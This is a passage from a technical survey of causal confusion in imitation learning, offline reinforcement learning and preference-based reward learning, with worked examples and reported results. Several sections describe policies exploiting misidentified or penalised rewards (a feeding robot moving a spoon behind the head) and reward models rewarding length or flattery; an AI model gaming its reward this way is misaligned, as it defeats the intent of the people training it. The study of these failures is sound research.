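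A learner without a microphone has to guess the first action. If it has cloned the driver's habit of repeating that action, it earns 0.5. If it instead chooses its second action by whether it can see an ambulance, it earns 1 whatever it guessed first. Both rules fit the recordings perfectly. The learner should ignore the previous action, even though the driver really does act on it.

Kumor and colleagues prove that the criterion is complete, meaning that if no choice of inputs satisfies it, no policy can guarantee the expert's performance. Their algorithm finds suitable inputs, if any exist, in time polynomial in the size of the graph. They tested it on four graphs with two actions each, using 10,000 random models per graph. The table gives the average difference between the expert's reward and the clone's for different choices of input.

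| Graph | Sequential criterion | The expert's inputs that the learner can see | Everything observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extra observation opens a path | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| The learner needs an input the expert didn't use | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| The second action can repair the first | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| Not imitable | No policy returned | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Neither simple rule for choosing inputs works on every graph, but the errors are tiny, even on graphs where successful imitation cannot be guaranteed. Hidden causes evidently do little harm in a typical random model, and the large losses come from models designed to produce them. Kumor and colleagues designed such a model for a second test, using motorway data, and their method came close to the expert's performance while the simple rules did not.

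### Long tasks

Applying the criterion to a task with thousands of steps is slow, and the list of inputs grows with every step. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* reports that 2,000 steps took 4.1 hours to compute. It instead solves a short version of the task and reuses the answer as a sliding window of recent inputs, which takes seconds. This is valid if the graph repeats at every step and no influence lasts longer than the window. A persistent hidden goal would violate the second condition.

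The experiments use the windy maze described earlier and a similar one in which tremors disturb a humanoid robot's vibration sensor. The causal version of each algorithm leaves out the disturbed sensor. SQIL is a reinforcement learning method that gives a reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's own. The table gives success rates.

| Task | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, causal inputs | SQIL, all inputs | SQIL, causal inputs |
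|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 0.0% | 90.7% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 0.0% | 45.0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 24.7% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

Choosing the right inputs makes a large difference in the first three tasks, but causal cloning still drifts off course in long mazes. The results are weaker evidence for the criterion itself, because the disturbances had a different distribution in the final test than in the demonstrations. When the distribution stayed the same, the policies that used the disturbed sensor did about as well as the others, and sometimes better. The experiment mainly shows the danger of relying on a sensor whose errors will change. In the coin example, by contrast, the extra input does harm even without such a change.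 According to the paper itself, the robot's hidden orientation also breaks the full condition for imitability, so the guarantee doesn't cover the paper's main example.

Whether to leave out a suspect input also depends on the size of the disturbance. When the compass error was 15% of its full strength, an adversarial imitation method solved the medium maze in 80.5% of runs with the compass and 76.6% without it. At 50%, SQIL with the compass never succeeded. An engineer who expects only small changes may prefer to keep the input, since removing it can lower the success rate.

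*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* concludes that confounding can't be diagnosed during training. That is too general, because in the second coin example, scored rollouts under unchanged conditions would reveal the difference between 2/3 and 3/4.

### Where the graph comes from

All these guarantees depend on someone supplying the right causal graph. Suppose an engineer studying the second coin example overlooks the arrow from U₂ to Z and assumes that Z depends only on U₁ and some unrelated noise. The engineer's graph then lacks the path to the reward, so Z meets the criterion for use as an input. The engineer would expect the clone to earn 3/4, but it would actually earn 2/3.

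This mistake can't be detected from the recordings, because they contain only X and Z, and both graphs can produce the same frequencies. If the recordings also contained the reward, the mistake would be detectable, because Z predicts the reward when X = 1 and under the wrong graph it should not. Without the reward, the engineer needs outside knowledge of how Z comes about. A sensible precaution is to run the criterion on every plausible graph and look for inputs that all of them allow, and in this case both graphs allow leaving out Z.

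An unnecessary arrow is less dangerous, because it can only make the answer more cautious. But it may lead an engineer to give up on a task where imitation would have worked. Kumor and colleagues consider the need for a graph fundamental, because an agent can't draw conclusions about hidden variables without some extra knowledge. The main experiments don't test how well people can supply the graph, because the researchers built the hidden causes themselves and so knew the right one.

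*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) also requires the engineer to know which arrows in the causal graph vanish in certain situations. For example, a tail light might not matter when the car ahead is far away. A few such facts can make imitation possible where it would be impossible given the graph alone, but deciding whether it is possible may be intractable in general.

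Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, need only a rough graph that shows whether hidden variables affect the reward, the next state or both. They use the recordings to calculate how badly a policy could do. In the first coin example, the expert takes each action only half the time and always earns 1 for it. A policy that always took the same action could average anything from 0.5 to 1.

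Ruan and colleagues prove that no policy is guaranteed to match the expert if hidden variables can affect both the reward and the next state. If they affect only one, the method can sometimes, but not always, find a policy with that guarantee. In the first coin example, no policy succeeds even though the coin affects only the reward. Over many steps, a learner may be able to compensate by reaching better states than the expert did.

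Since 2025, researchers have reduced the need for a custom graph, but their methods still rely on assumptions. Chen and colleagues model how observations and actions influence one another without a given graph, but they assume independent errors, which rules out hidden confounders. Shao and colleagues use one general structure for many tasks and treat the earlier history as an instrument, a variable that affects the observed state but is unrelated to the hidden disturbance in the expert's action. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) also includes a step for identifying valid instruments and tests it in three simulated environments. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, from July 2026, still takes the full graph as given and lists learning it from data as an open problem.

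## Estimating the expert's policy despite hidden causes

Even when a causal graph alone can't guarantee that a policy will match the expert, stronger assumptions can make it possible to estimate the expert's rule from recordings. For example, we might assume that the wind adds to a drone pilot's commands and dies down after a few seconds.

### Noise that persists from one action to the next

*Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury et al., 2022) describes a pilot demonstrating straight flight while a persistent gust, the hidden confounder, pushes the drone to the left. The recordings show a drone that is already on the left moving further left, so a clone may learn to turn left whenever it is on the left.

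Their remedy, taken from econometrics, uses the previous state as an instrument. That state influences the current one but came before the latest gust. The previous state must also affect the current action only through the current state.

A small linear example shows how this works. Suppose the expert intends to choose −0.5 times the current state, but noise changes the action:

aₜ = −0.5sₜ + uₜ, uₜ = eₜ + eₜ₋₁, sₜ₊₁ = aₜ + wₜ.

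The shocks e and w are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The shock eₜ₋₁ changes the previous action, and therefore the current state, but it also changes the current action directly. Cloning can't separate these two effects:

- The state has variance 8/3, and its covariance with the noise uₜ is 1.
- Its covariance with the action is therefore −0.5 × 8/3 + 1 = −1/3.
- Cloning estimates the expert's rule as (−1/3) / (8/3) = −0.125.

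With more data, this estimate approaches −0.125 instead of the correct value, −0.5. The instrumental estimate divides the previous state's covariance with the current action (1/6) by its covariance with the current state (−1/3), which gives −0.5.

The clone's error does little harm in this example. Under the same noise, the state's variance is 2.79 when the clone acts and 2.67 when the expert does. The instrument is weak because the correlation between successive states is only −0.125. With Gaussian shocks, the instrumental estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 after 1,000 steps and 0.06 after 10,000.

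Comparing the two estimates tests for hidden noise. Swamy and colleagues prove that, in each state, the cloned action minus the instrumental one equals the average noise, here 0.375sₜ. A large difference in a large dataset suggests persistent noise and shows which states it affects most, though an invalid instrument can also produce one.

### From one number to a whole policy

For a neural network, the same idea becomes a condition on the policy's average error:

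E[aₜ − π(sₜ) | sₜ₋₁] = 0.

Cloning penalises the error on every step. This condition only requires the errors to average to zero across steps with the same previous state, so the noise can cancel out.

Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms. DoubIL uses a simulator:

1. Train an ordinary clone.
2. From each recorded state, simulate one step with the clone, including noise, to get new versions of the next state.
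3. Train a second policy so that its average action in those simulated states matches the average action the expert took next.

The simulated states contain fresh noise unrelated to the noise in the recorded actions, so step 3 has to compare averages. Fitting each recorded action to a single simulated state, as the published pseudocode suggests, would give about −0.008 in the linear example. The implementation described in the appendix avoids this by using several samples per state.

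ResiduIL needs no simulator. It trains one network to predict, from the previous state, the difference between the expert's action and the policy's, and it trains the policy to make that difference unpredictable.

The researchers tested both algorithms on a simulated lunar lander and two simulated robots. They added Gaussian noise to the expert's actions, and the noise lasted exactly as long as the algorithms assumed. Both algorithms recovered the intended actions more accurately than cloning, and on the robots they nearly matched the expert's performance with enough data.

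### Separating the expert's knowledge from noise

In the airline-pricing example from the first section, the learner should try to infer the seasonal patterns that the staff know about but filter out the fluctuating costs. Shao and colleagues developed DML-IL to do both. ("DML" stands for double machine learning, a statistical technique for two-stage estimates.) They assume that

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, xₜ) + nₜ,

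where π_E is the expert's policy, xₜ is what only the expert knows and nₜ is noise that neither the expert nor the learner observes. The noise has mean zero and is independent of noise k or more steps earlier.

The learner can't observe xₜ, so its target is the expert's average intended action given the history hₜ of states and actions, E[π_E(sₜ, xₜ) | hₜ]. The history up to k steps ago serves as the instrument, which gives the moment condition

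E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0.

DML-IL first trains a model to generate possible continuations of an old history, then trains the policy on these continuations. As in DoubIL, the policy's average action has to match the expert's average action for each old history. Fitting the policy to individual history-action pairs generated by the model would reproduce the correlation in the recordings.

The moment condition has a weakness that Shao and colleagues do not discuss. An ordinary clone that receives the full history also satisfies it, because the clone's errors average zero given any full history and so also average zero given any older part of that history. In the linear example, a clone with access to the last two states would choose about −0.119sₜ + 0.048sₜ₋₁. Given the previous state, this action has the same average as the expert's −0.5sₜ. The condition therefore identifies the right policy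 only if the policy class excludes the clone. Otherwise, the result depends on which solution training happens to reach.

This also affects the guarantee. Let J be the expected total reward over T steps. The imitation gap is at most

J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ T²(cεν + 2δ).

Here ε is the remaining error in the moment condition, and c depends on the noise distribution. The term δ measures how much of the expert's extra knowledge cannot be inferred from the history. The term ν is the largest ratio of a policy's error in imitating the expert to its error in the moment condition, so a weak instrument makes it large. If the policy class contains the clone, ν is infinite. Even when ν is finite, the bound can be too loose to be useful. With T = 500 and δ = 0.001, the second term alone is 500, which is the most a run can lose if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

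The experiments are more encouraging. Shao and colleagues tested the methods on three robots simulated in MuJoCo (Ant, Half Cheetah and Hopper) that had to follow a changing target speed known only to the expert. Noise disturbed the robots' states and actions. Each learner received 40 expert runs of 500 steps. DML-IL earned the highest rewards on all three robots. ResiduIL filtered out much of the noise but couldn't infer the target speed. Behavioral cloning failed to learn useful policies, even when given history.

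The researchers divided each change in the robot's recorded position by the target speed, which made it possible to infer that speed from the history. In a real dataset, the history might contain no such clue. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since two other methods for solving the same moment condition failed on Ant.

### When the noise lasts longer than assumed

An instrument that still shares noise with the current action can give a worse estimate than no instrument. Suppose each shock in the linear example lasts one step longer, so that uₜ = eₜ + eₜ₋₁ + eₜ₋₂. Cloning now estimates −0.05, while using the previous state as the instrument gives −6.5. A policy that multiplied every deviation by −6.5 would quickly lose control. The state from two steps ago is a valid instrument and gives −0.5.

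Shao and colleagues tested this mistake by giving DML-IL values of k that were too small for the noise, which lasted ten steps. The table gives average rewards, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert without noise scores 1.

| Assumed k | Half Cheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
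| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

On Half Cheetah, reward fell sharply only once the error was more than moderate, whereas performance on ticket pricing declined steadily. The standard deviations on Half Cheetah are between 0.12 and 0.31, so the small differences at the top of the table mean little.

A larger k than necessary keeps the instrument valid but usually weakens it. In the original linear example, going back two steps instead of one halves the correlation with the current state, so the same precision takes four times as much data. In the ticket task, DML-IL with 20-step noise did little better than ResiduIL, because a history that ended 20 steps ago contained little information about current demand.

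The recordings generally can't confirm that k is large enough. Shao and colleagues recommend choosing k from knowledge of the task, then using indirect checks, such as testing whether the instrument is related to the policy's remaining errors.

The methods also assume that noise is added to the action. If wind changed how strongly the drone responded to each command, the moment condition would no longer follow. Shao and colleagues consider this assumption a serious limitation in healthcare, where the effects of hidden variables are often nonlinear. Swamy and colleagues, by contrast, list intensive care among their examples of persistent noise.

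### Using imperfect measurements of the hidden cause

Sometimes the recordings contain a noisy measurement of what the expert responded to. For example, a driver may judge how slippery the road is, while the learner has only an unreliable sensor. As with the compass in the windy maze, a clone that relies on this sensor can fail if the sensor's errors change.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) uses such measurements during training but leaves them out of the final policy. Its method, CausIL, estimates how the expert would act if someone set the current state to s without changing how common each hidden condition is, then chooses the most likely action. The estimate requires two proxies, which are variables that carry information about the hidden cause: the noisy measurement and the previous state.

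Suppose a driver brakes early whenever the road is slippery, which is 30% of the time. The sensor reports "slippery" on 80% of slippery roads and 20% of dry ones. Slow driving is more common on slippery roads, so among steps where the car is moving slowly, the recordings might show the following:

| Speed one step earlier | Driver brakes early | Sensor reports "slippery" |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 56% |
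| Slow | 90% | 74% |

Early braking rises by 30 percentage points between the two rows, and sensor reports of "slippery" rise by 18, so each point in the sensor reports corresponds to about 1.67 points of braking. Across all recorded steps, at all speeds, the sensor reports "slippery" 38% of the time. That is 18 points below the first row, so the estimated probability of early braking is 30 points lower, which gives 60% − 30% = 30%. This matches the true share of slippery roads, which the learner never observed.

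With more categories, the same calculation uses matrices:

P(action if state is set to s) = P(A | Z, s) P(W | Z, s)⁻¹ P(W),

where A is the action, Z the previous state and W the measurement. For continuous variables, CausIL learns a function of the measurement and the current state that takes the place of the matrix inverse.

In the example, a clone would brake early at low speed, but CausIL would not. If slow driving is still a sign of a slippery road, the clone is the better choice, because it agrees with the driver in at least 60% of slow steps and CausIL in at most 40%. In a city where cars are slow because of traffic, and only 30% of slow steps are on slippery roads, CausIL agrees with the driver in 70% of slow steps and the clone in 30%. CausIL is therefore useful when the relationship between the state and the hidden cause is likely to change, but it can fail if the hidden cause itself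 becomes more or less common.

Weak proxies make the estimate unstable. If the sensor reported "slippery" on 52% of slippery roads and 48% of dry ones, the two rows of the table would differ by only 1.2 points. A one-point error in the overall reporting rate would then change the estimate by 25 points, compared with 1.7 points for the better sensor. If the sensor responded at random, the calculation would be impossible. The proxies also need at least as many possible values as the hidden cause.

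Two further assumptions can fail. The previous state may affect the expert's action only through the current state and the hidden cause. This fails if the driver sticks to an earlier plan. The sensor's errors must also not depend on the state, so a sensor less accurate at low speed would also bias the result.

Bo and Ghassami tested CausIL on real vital signs from intensive-care patients, but simulated the clinicians' decisions. The hidden cause was the patient's lactate level. When the patient population or the measurement errors changed, CausIL matched the simulated expert's choices more closely than clones with and without the measurement did. The test used recorded patient histories, so it doesn't show what would happen if the policy's own decisions affected later states.

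### When a sequence model learns from its own actions

A sequence model predicts the next item from everything that came before it. This can help a learner infer what the expert knows, but the model can also wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the task. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues call this error a delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021).

Suppose one of two buttons, A or B, is correct throughout a run. The expert knows which one and always presses it. After every press, a light turns green for correct or red for incorrect, and it is right 80% of the time. In the recordings, a first press on A always means that A is correct, so the model learns to press A again whatever the light shows.

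When the model acts on its own, it has to guess the first button. If it presses A and the light turns red, it still predicts another A, because in the recordings only an expert who knew A was correct would have pressed it. It therefore repeats its first guess throughout the run and is right in only half of all runs. The behavior resembles the copycat problem, but here it arises because the learner can't observe the variable that determined the expert's action.

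The correct calculation treats the model's own press as an intervention. A random press gives no information about which button is correct, so only the light counts:

P(A is correct | do(press A), red) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The model should therefore switch to B. After nine lights, choosing the button that most of them favoured would be right about 98% of the time.

Expert labels on the learner's own runs, as in DAgger, can teach this rule. When the learner has guessed A and the light is red, an expert who knows the answer will label B as the right action 80% of the time. The learner's earlier press no longer predicts the label, but the light does. *Shaking the foundations* calls this a counterfactual teaching signal because the label is what the expert would have done in the learner's place. The model learns to predict observations, by contrast, from what actually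 happened.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks like this, where the learner can't match the expert at first but can once the history reveals the hidden context. It proves that methods that run the learner during training are better suited to such tasks than methods that use only recordings, because the learner can practise recovering from its early mistakes. This holds even when the learner never queries an expert.

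The labels help only if later observations reveal the context. Without the light, the expert would label A and B equally often after any history, and the learner would still be right only half the time. The person labelling the runs must also know the hidden context in each one, which may be difficult for, say, a doctor labelling a case from incomplete records.

Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026) found a similar pattern in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, where they trained policies to assign patients to physicians by imitating optimisation programs. DAgger gave meaningful gains mainly when the expert had full information that the learner lacked. However, the best policies came from an expert that planned for several possible futures without knowing what would happen. An engineer who can choose the expert may therefore get a better policy from one that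 faces the same uncertainty as the learner than from one that has full information.

### When the context distribution is unknown

Recordings that omit the context may not be enough to determine the expert's policy if nobody knows how common each context was. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove this in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by constructing two different expert policies that produce the same distribution of actions under two different context distributions.

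For example, suppose the recordings show a doctor choosing treatment A for 70% of patients and treatment B for 30%, but don't include a test result that the doctor used. The doctor might give A to patients who test positive, if 70% of patients do, or to patients who test negative, if only 30% test positive. Both explanations fit the recordings exactly but lead to opposite treatments for every patient.

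More recordings of the same kind would not settle the question, even for a learner that will see the test result once deployed. Knowing that 70% of the recorded patients tested positive would rule out the second explanation. But if half of the patients had tested positive and half had received each treatment, knowing the exact proportions would not help. An engineer could instead ask the doctor which treatment they would choose for each test result, or recover the test results for a small sample of the recorded patients.

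## Causal confusion in offline reinforcement learning and reward learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner derives a policy from a fixed set of recorded steps. Each step contains a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The recorded actions may be good or bad, so the learner estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s, and prefers actions with high values.

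Causal confusion here means crediting the reward to the wrong feature. For example, a learner might conclude that braking is rewarded when the dashboard light is on. In imitation learning, the expert's labels can contradict that rule, but here no label gives the right action. Only recorded rewards can contradict the rule, and each one shows the result of the recorded action alone.

Reward learning adds a further risk. People compare pairs of runs, a network learns a reward function from their choices, and a policy then trains on that reward. If the reward function relies on a nuisance variable, the policy will optimize for that variable.

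### Sampling uncertain steps more often

Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, built three datasets with a misleading cue:

- In Traffic-World, a car on a grid has to cross a traffic light, usually behind other cars. A tile in the corner turns yellow when the car ahead has stopped. Obeying the tile is right in 98% of recorded steps, but not when the learner's car is first in the queue at a red light.
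- In a maze, the goal is in the top-right corner in 6,000 recorded episodes and in a random place in 200. (The appendix swaps these numbers, apparently by mistake.)
- In the Atari racing game Enduro, the screen shows the previous action. The researchers tried this on 20 games, but only a few showed clear harm.

Training normally draws recorded steps uniformly. Gupta and colleagues instead draw them according to how much an ensemble of networks disagrees:

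1. Train several Q-networks on uniformly drawn steps for one epoch.
2. For each recorded step, calculate every network's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is an average of the action values that gives more weight to the higher ones.
3. Score the step by the variance of the advantage across the networks.
4. Draw training steps with probability proportional to their scores, and recompute the scores every few updates.

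The advantage matters because networks can differ in their Q-values and still rank actions the same way. If one network assigns 10 to braking and 8 to driving on, and another assigns 15 and 13, both rank braking higher by the same margin. The researchers also tried scoring steps by temporal-difference error, the gap between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. That score can also be high for steps with random rewards, which a network can't learn to predict.

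In Traffic-World, uniform sampling needed four times as many updates with the yellow tile as without it. Sampling by variance removed almost all of this delay. In the maze, active sampling matched uniform sampling's best result in half the training steps, but both ended with similar rewards. On Enduro, active sampling earned about 40% more reward, and it did better with 70% of the data than uniform sampling did with all of it.

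The maze results are the best evidence that active sampling reduces causal confusion and does not just speed up learning. Learners with and without active sampling did equally well when the goal was in its usual corner, and differed only when it was elsewhere. For Traffic-World and Enduro, the paper reports no results for active sampling on the data without the cue, so part of the gain there may be a general improvement in learning.

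The experiments also bear on whether an ensemble can detect a shortcut that all its members share. In Traffic-World, steps where the recorded driver moved on despite a yellow tile had disagreement scores around the 98th percentile after the first epoch. But the networks had already trained on those steps, so the scores don't show that the networks would disagree about a situation missing from the data.

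### Why the dataset must contain exceptions

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 steps. A learner that follows the cue is wrong in 100 of them, and one that follows the true cause is wrong in 200. As in the traffic-light example, uniform training favours the cue because its error is lower, at 1% rather than 2%.

If the exceptions make up a share p of the data and the learner draws each one k times as often as an ordinary step, their share of training is

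kp / (kp + 1 − p).

With p = 0.01 and k = 10, this share is 9.2%. The cue now gives the wrong action in that share of the training draws, while the cause still does so in 2%, so training favours the cause. But if p is 0, the share is 0 for every k, because resampling can change the weight of exceptions but can't create them. It also repeats the same 100 steps, and Gupta and colleagues found that repeated sampling could make the estimated values of neighbouring steps grow out of control.

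The required share may be much higher than in this example. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learned to run searches on maths problems because of a superficial cue in the prompt. The habit was clear when the cue matched the task in at least 80% of training cases and largely disappeared at 70% or below. To raise the share of exceptions from 1% to 30%, a learner would have to draw each one about 42 times as often as an ordinary step. These agents learned by practising rather than from a fixed dataset, and the paper leaves open whether the threshold applies elsewhere.

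A standard correction can also undo the resampling. Many programs give frequently drawn steps a smaller weight in the loss, so that the average stays the same as under uniform sampling. In the example, a weight of 0.109 for each exception would bring the exceptions back to 1% of the total. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores*, found that the full correction made training match uniform sampling, so they left it out. Gupta and colleagues also got better results without it.

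Saxena and Scheinker choose steps by how far they lie from the rest of the data, which requires no ensemble. Their default version scores a step by its single most extreme feature, so it can miss a step whose features are unusual only in combination. In the invented 100-frame drive, the default version would raise the two frames where the pedestrian and the light disagree from 2% of draws to only about 4%, while a version that uses all the features and their correlations would raise them to about 51%.

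In one test, a simulated arm had to push an object around an obstacle, and single steps did not reveal the rare cases. Scoring short stretches of movement relative to the goal raised success on those cases from 49% to 69%. A learner given information about which cases were rare reached 74%.

### A reward model that passes its test

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the same fault in learned rewards. Their reward model follows the usual formula, in which the probability that a person prefers run B to run A is

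exp r(B) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)),

where r is the total learned reward of a run. The main tasks were moving a robot arm to a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching a person's itch, all in simulation. A program chose the better run in each pair by the true reward, so the labels in the main experiment contained no human error.

| Task | Held-out accuracy, largest dataset | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 | Success, 52,326 | Success, policy trained on true reward |
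|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

As with cloned policies, held-out accuracy did not reveal the fault. The learned reward scored the bad policy above the good one on all three tasks (277 to 124 on feeding), so poor policy training does not explain these results.

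The feeding robot had learned to move the spoon behind the person's head. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward penalises |d|, among other things, but the reward model had learned to penalise d. The two penalties agree when the spoon is in front of the mouth, as it was in most recorded runs. Ten centimetres behind the mouth, the true penalty is 10, but the learned penalty is −10, which counts as a bonus. Optimising the policy for high reward led it to this error.

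### Features, model size and the source of the preferences

Removing input features that had no influence on the true reward greatly improved performance on the reaching task. The policy did worse the more of them remained. With joint speeds in the input, the arm folded up and spun, because speed correlated slightly with reward in the data. Removing such features didn't help with feeding, where the misread feature did influence the true reward.

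Larger reward models did not reliably help. Only the feeding task, with the largest dataset, improved steadily with model size. On the reaching task, increasing model size helped at first, but the largest model did worse than the smallest. In one comparison, the larger model's learned reward was closer to the true reward on the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233, where 0 means equivalent) but further from it on the states the policy reached (0.707 against 0.598).

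The source of the recorded runs made less difference than might be expected, and less than the labels did. On the reaching task, expert runs with random actions added worked at least as well as runs from partly trained policies. When simulated people sometimes chose the worse run, or skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, the resulting policies were much worse than with perfect labels, although test accuracy was just as high. In one test with only about 3% of the labels wrong, adding more comparisons with the same error rate seemed to make the policy worse.

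Performance suffered most when causes of the reward were unobserved. When the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded in 99.0% of runs.

Tien and colleagues tried two remedies without success. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data made the results worse, because the policy learned to exploit the penalty too. In a test they call preliminary, they also labelled new runs from the current policy over 50 rounds, much as DAgger does, but performance stayed poor. One possible reason is that a comparison records which run was better but not which feature made it better.

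### Choosing, adding and explaining comparisons

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) choose preference comparisons more carefully. In one of their grid tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

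IMPEC selects the recorded run whose rank would give the most information about the model's weights. A person compares this run with others in a ranked list until its place is clear. Its place then determines its order relative to every other run in the list, so no further questions are needed.

IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, for example 17.7 against 8.7 on a task with lava to avoid. The evidence is weak, since each average covers five training runs and the p-value was below 0.05 on only one task. In a separate test, 2 of 25 runs failed with IMPEC and 6 of 25 without it. Like active sampling, IMPEC also requires recorded runs in which the cue and the goal do not occur together.

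Another approach creates the missing exceptions. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, study language models that learn from preferences between responses, where length or flattery can predict the preferred response. They point out that more comparisons from the same distribution do not remove this reliance. They therefore add ties, pairs of responses of equal quality that differ only in the nuisance. If m is the difference between the model's rewards for the two responses, the loss on a tie is

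−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

where σ is the logistic function. This is lowest at m = 0, so training pushes the model to score both responses equally. Ties with a large |m| push hardest, and choosing those achieved similar reductions in reliance with fewer ties than random selection. A program can make the ties by altering existing responses, but someone has to know the nuisance and how to change it without changing the quality.

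Unlabelled data from the new setting can sometimes also help. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), a reward model had to pick the odd one out among five foods. When the other four were always fruit in training, it apparently learned to choose "not a fruit" and often did no better than chance on other categories. Adding unlabelled examples of those categories to the training data corrected this.

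A person comparing two runs can also give the reason for their preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, turn that reason into a direction in the model's feature space. They train the model so that the part of each run's features along that direction accounts for the preference, while the remaining part gives both runs about the same reward.

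In their test, a simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, which was always red in training. When the colours were swapped, an ordinary reward model ranked 54.0% of pairs correctly. A model trained on this task and on another in which the larger cube was blue reached 60.0%, and adding reasons raised this to 82.0%. With reasons for only a quarter of the pairs, accuracy was still 78.3%. A program supplied the same correct reason every time, "the cube is larger", so the test doesn't show how well the method handles vague or mistaken reasons.

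### What the feedback would cost a person

Active sampling in offline reinforcement learning takes computation but no human time, provided the exceptions are already in the data. Reward learning needs human comparisons. None of these papers gives a measured time per comparison, so the table assumes ten seconds.

| Training data | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Tien and colleagues, largest dataset | 52,326 | 145 hours |
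| Tien and colleagues, 50 rounds of new labels | at least 22,250 | 62 hours |
| IMPEC, simpler tasks | 300 | 50 minutes |
| Ordinary preference learning, as consistent as IMPEC | 1,500 | 4.2 hours |
| Hwang and colleagues, one task | 1,000 | 2.8 hours, plus the reasons |

The first figure overstates the work required. The dataset contains every pair among 324 runs, so someone who answered consistently could sort the runs with about 2,400 comparisons, in less than seven hours. But one wrong answer during sorting can misplace a run and so mislabel many pairs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti acknowledge that IMPEC may be sensitive to such noise.

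Stating reasons takes relatively little time. If each takes five seconds, 250 reasons would add about 21 minutes to the time spent on the 1,000 comparisons. Hwang and colleagues also found that ordinary preference learning soon stopped improving as they added comparisons, whereas accuracy with reasons rose to 91.3% at 2,000 comparisons.

If the recordings contain no exceptions and nobody can construct them, someone has to collect new interaction data by moving the goal, swapping the colours or putting the car first in the queue.
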